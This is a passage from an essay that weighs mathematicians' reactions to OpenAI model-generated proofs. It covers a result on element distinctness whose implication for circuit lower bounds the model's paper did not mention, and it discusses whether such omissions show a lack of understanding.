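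The octopus argument is weak here because people, too, have contact with the polytopes in this construction only through symbols. Huiberts, relying on an AI tool, reports that the smallest one has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

Mathematicians have said more about the ideas in an earlier batch of OpenAI's proofs, from October. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in the solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as they could be, and he called those solutions "deeply creative". The technique was already known, so the solutions contain a new combination rather than a new structure. But extending a concept by recognising that a tool fits a problem its inventor never connected with it is demanding.

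Le (2026) writes in *OpenAI Math Dump Hits My Home* that he had worked for over a decade on two of the October problems, which concern distances in networks. He had always believed they remained unsolved because his field lacked a serious understanding of those distances, and he now hopes to gain it from the proofs. If he was right, it is hard to see how the model could have solved them without something that functions like that understanding. But he may have been wrong, and the problems may not have required it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise describes clever new ideas that human mathematicians do not yet understand.

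Another of OpenAI's proofs from 24 November reflects less well on the model. The proof is about how fast a computer can multiply matrices, and along the way the model proved a result about checking whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that this result settled a question open since the 1970s. It implies that circuits of simple logic gates for this task must grow faster than the list does. The paper did not mention this implication. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and concluded that the model had missed the significance of its own result.

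The omission is smaller than it sounds. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) explains that the model's result concerns a different kind of network, so the statement about circuits requires a further argument, though Zamir considers it a short one. People miss such connections too. In *Missed Opportunities* (1972), the physicist Freeman Dyson describes finding formulas in number theory that worked for certain numbers, such as 3, 8, 10, 14 and 15. These are also the dimensions of symmetry structures that he knew well from physics, but he never made the connection. That does not show that he understood neither subject.

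A paper that omits a consequence also doesn't show that its author couldn't have seen it. OpenAI could test this by giving the model its own result in a new session, without the rest of the paper, and asking what follows for circuits. If the model found the answer, it would have understood enough all along but not looked for the consequence.
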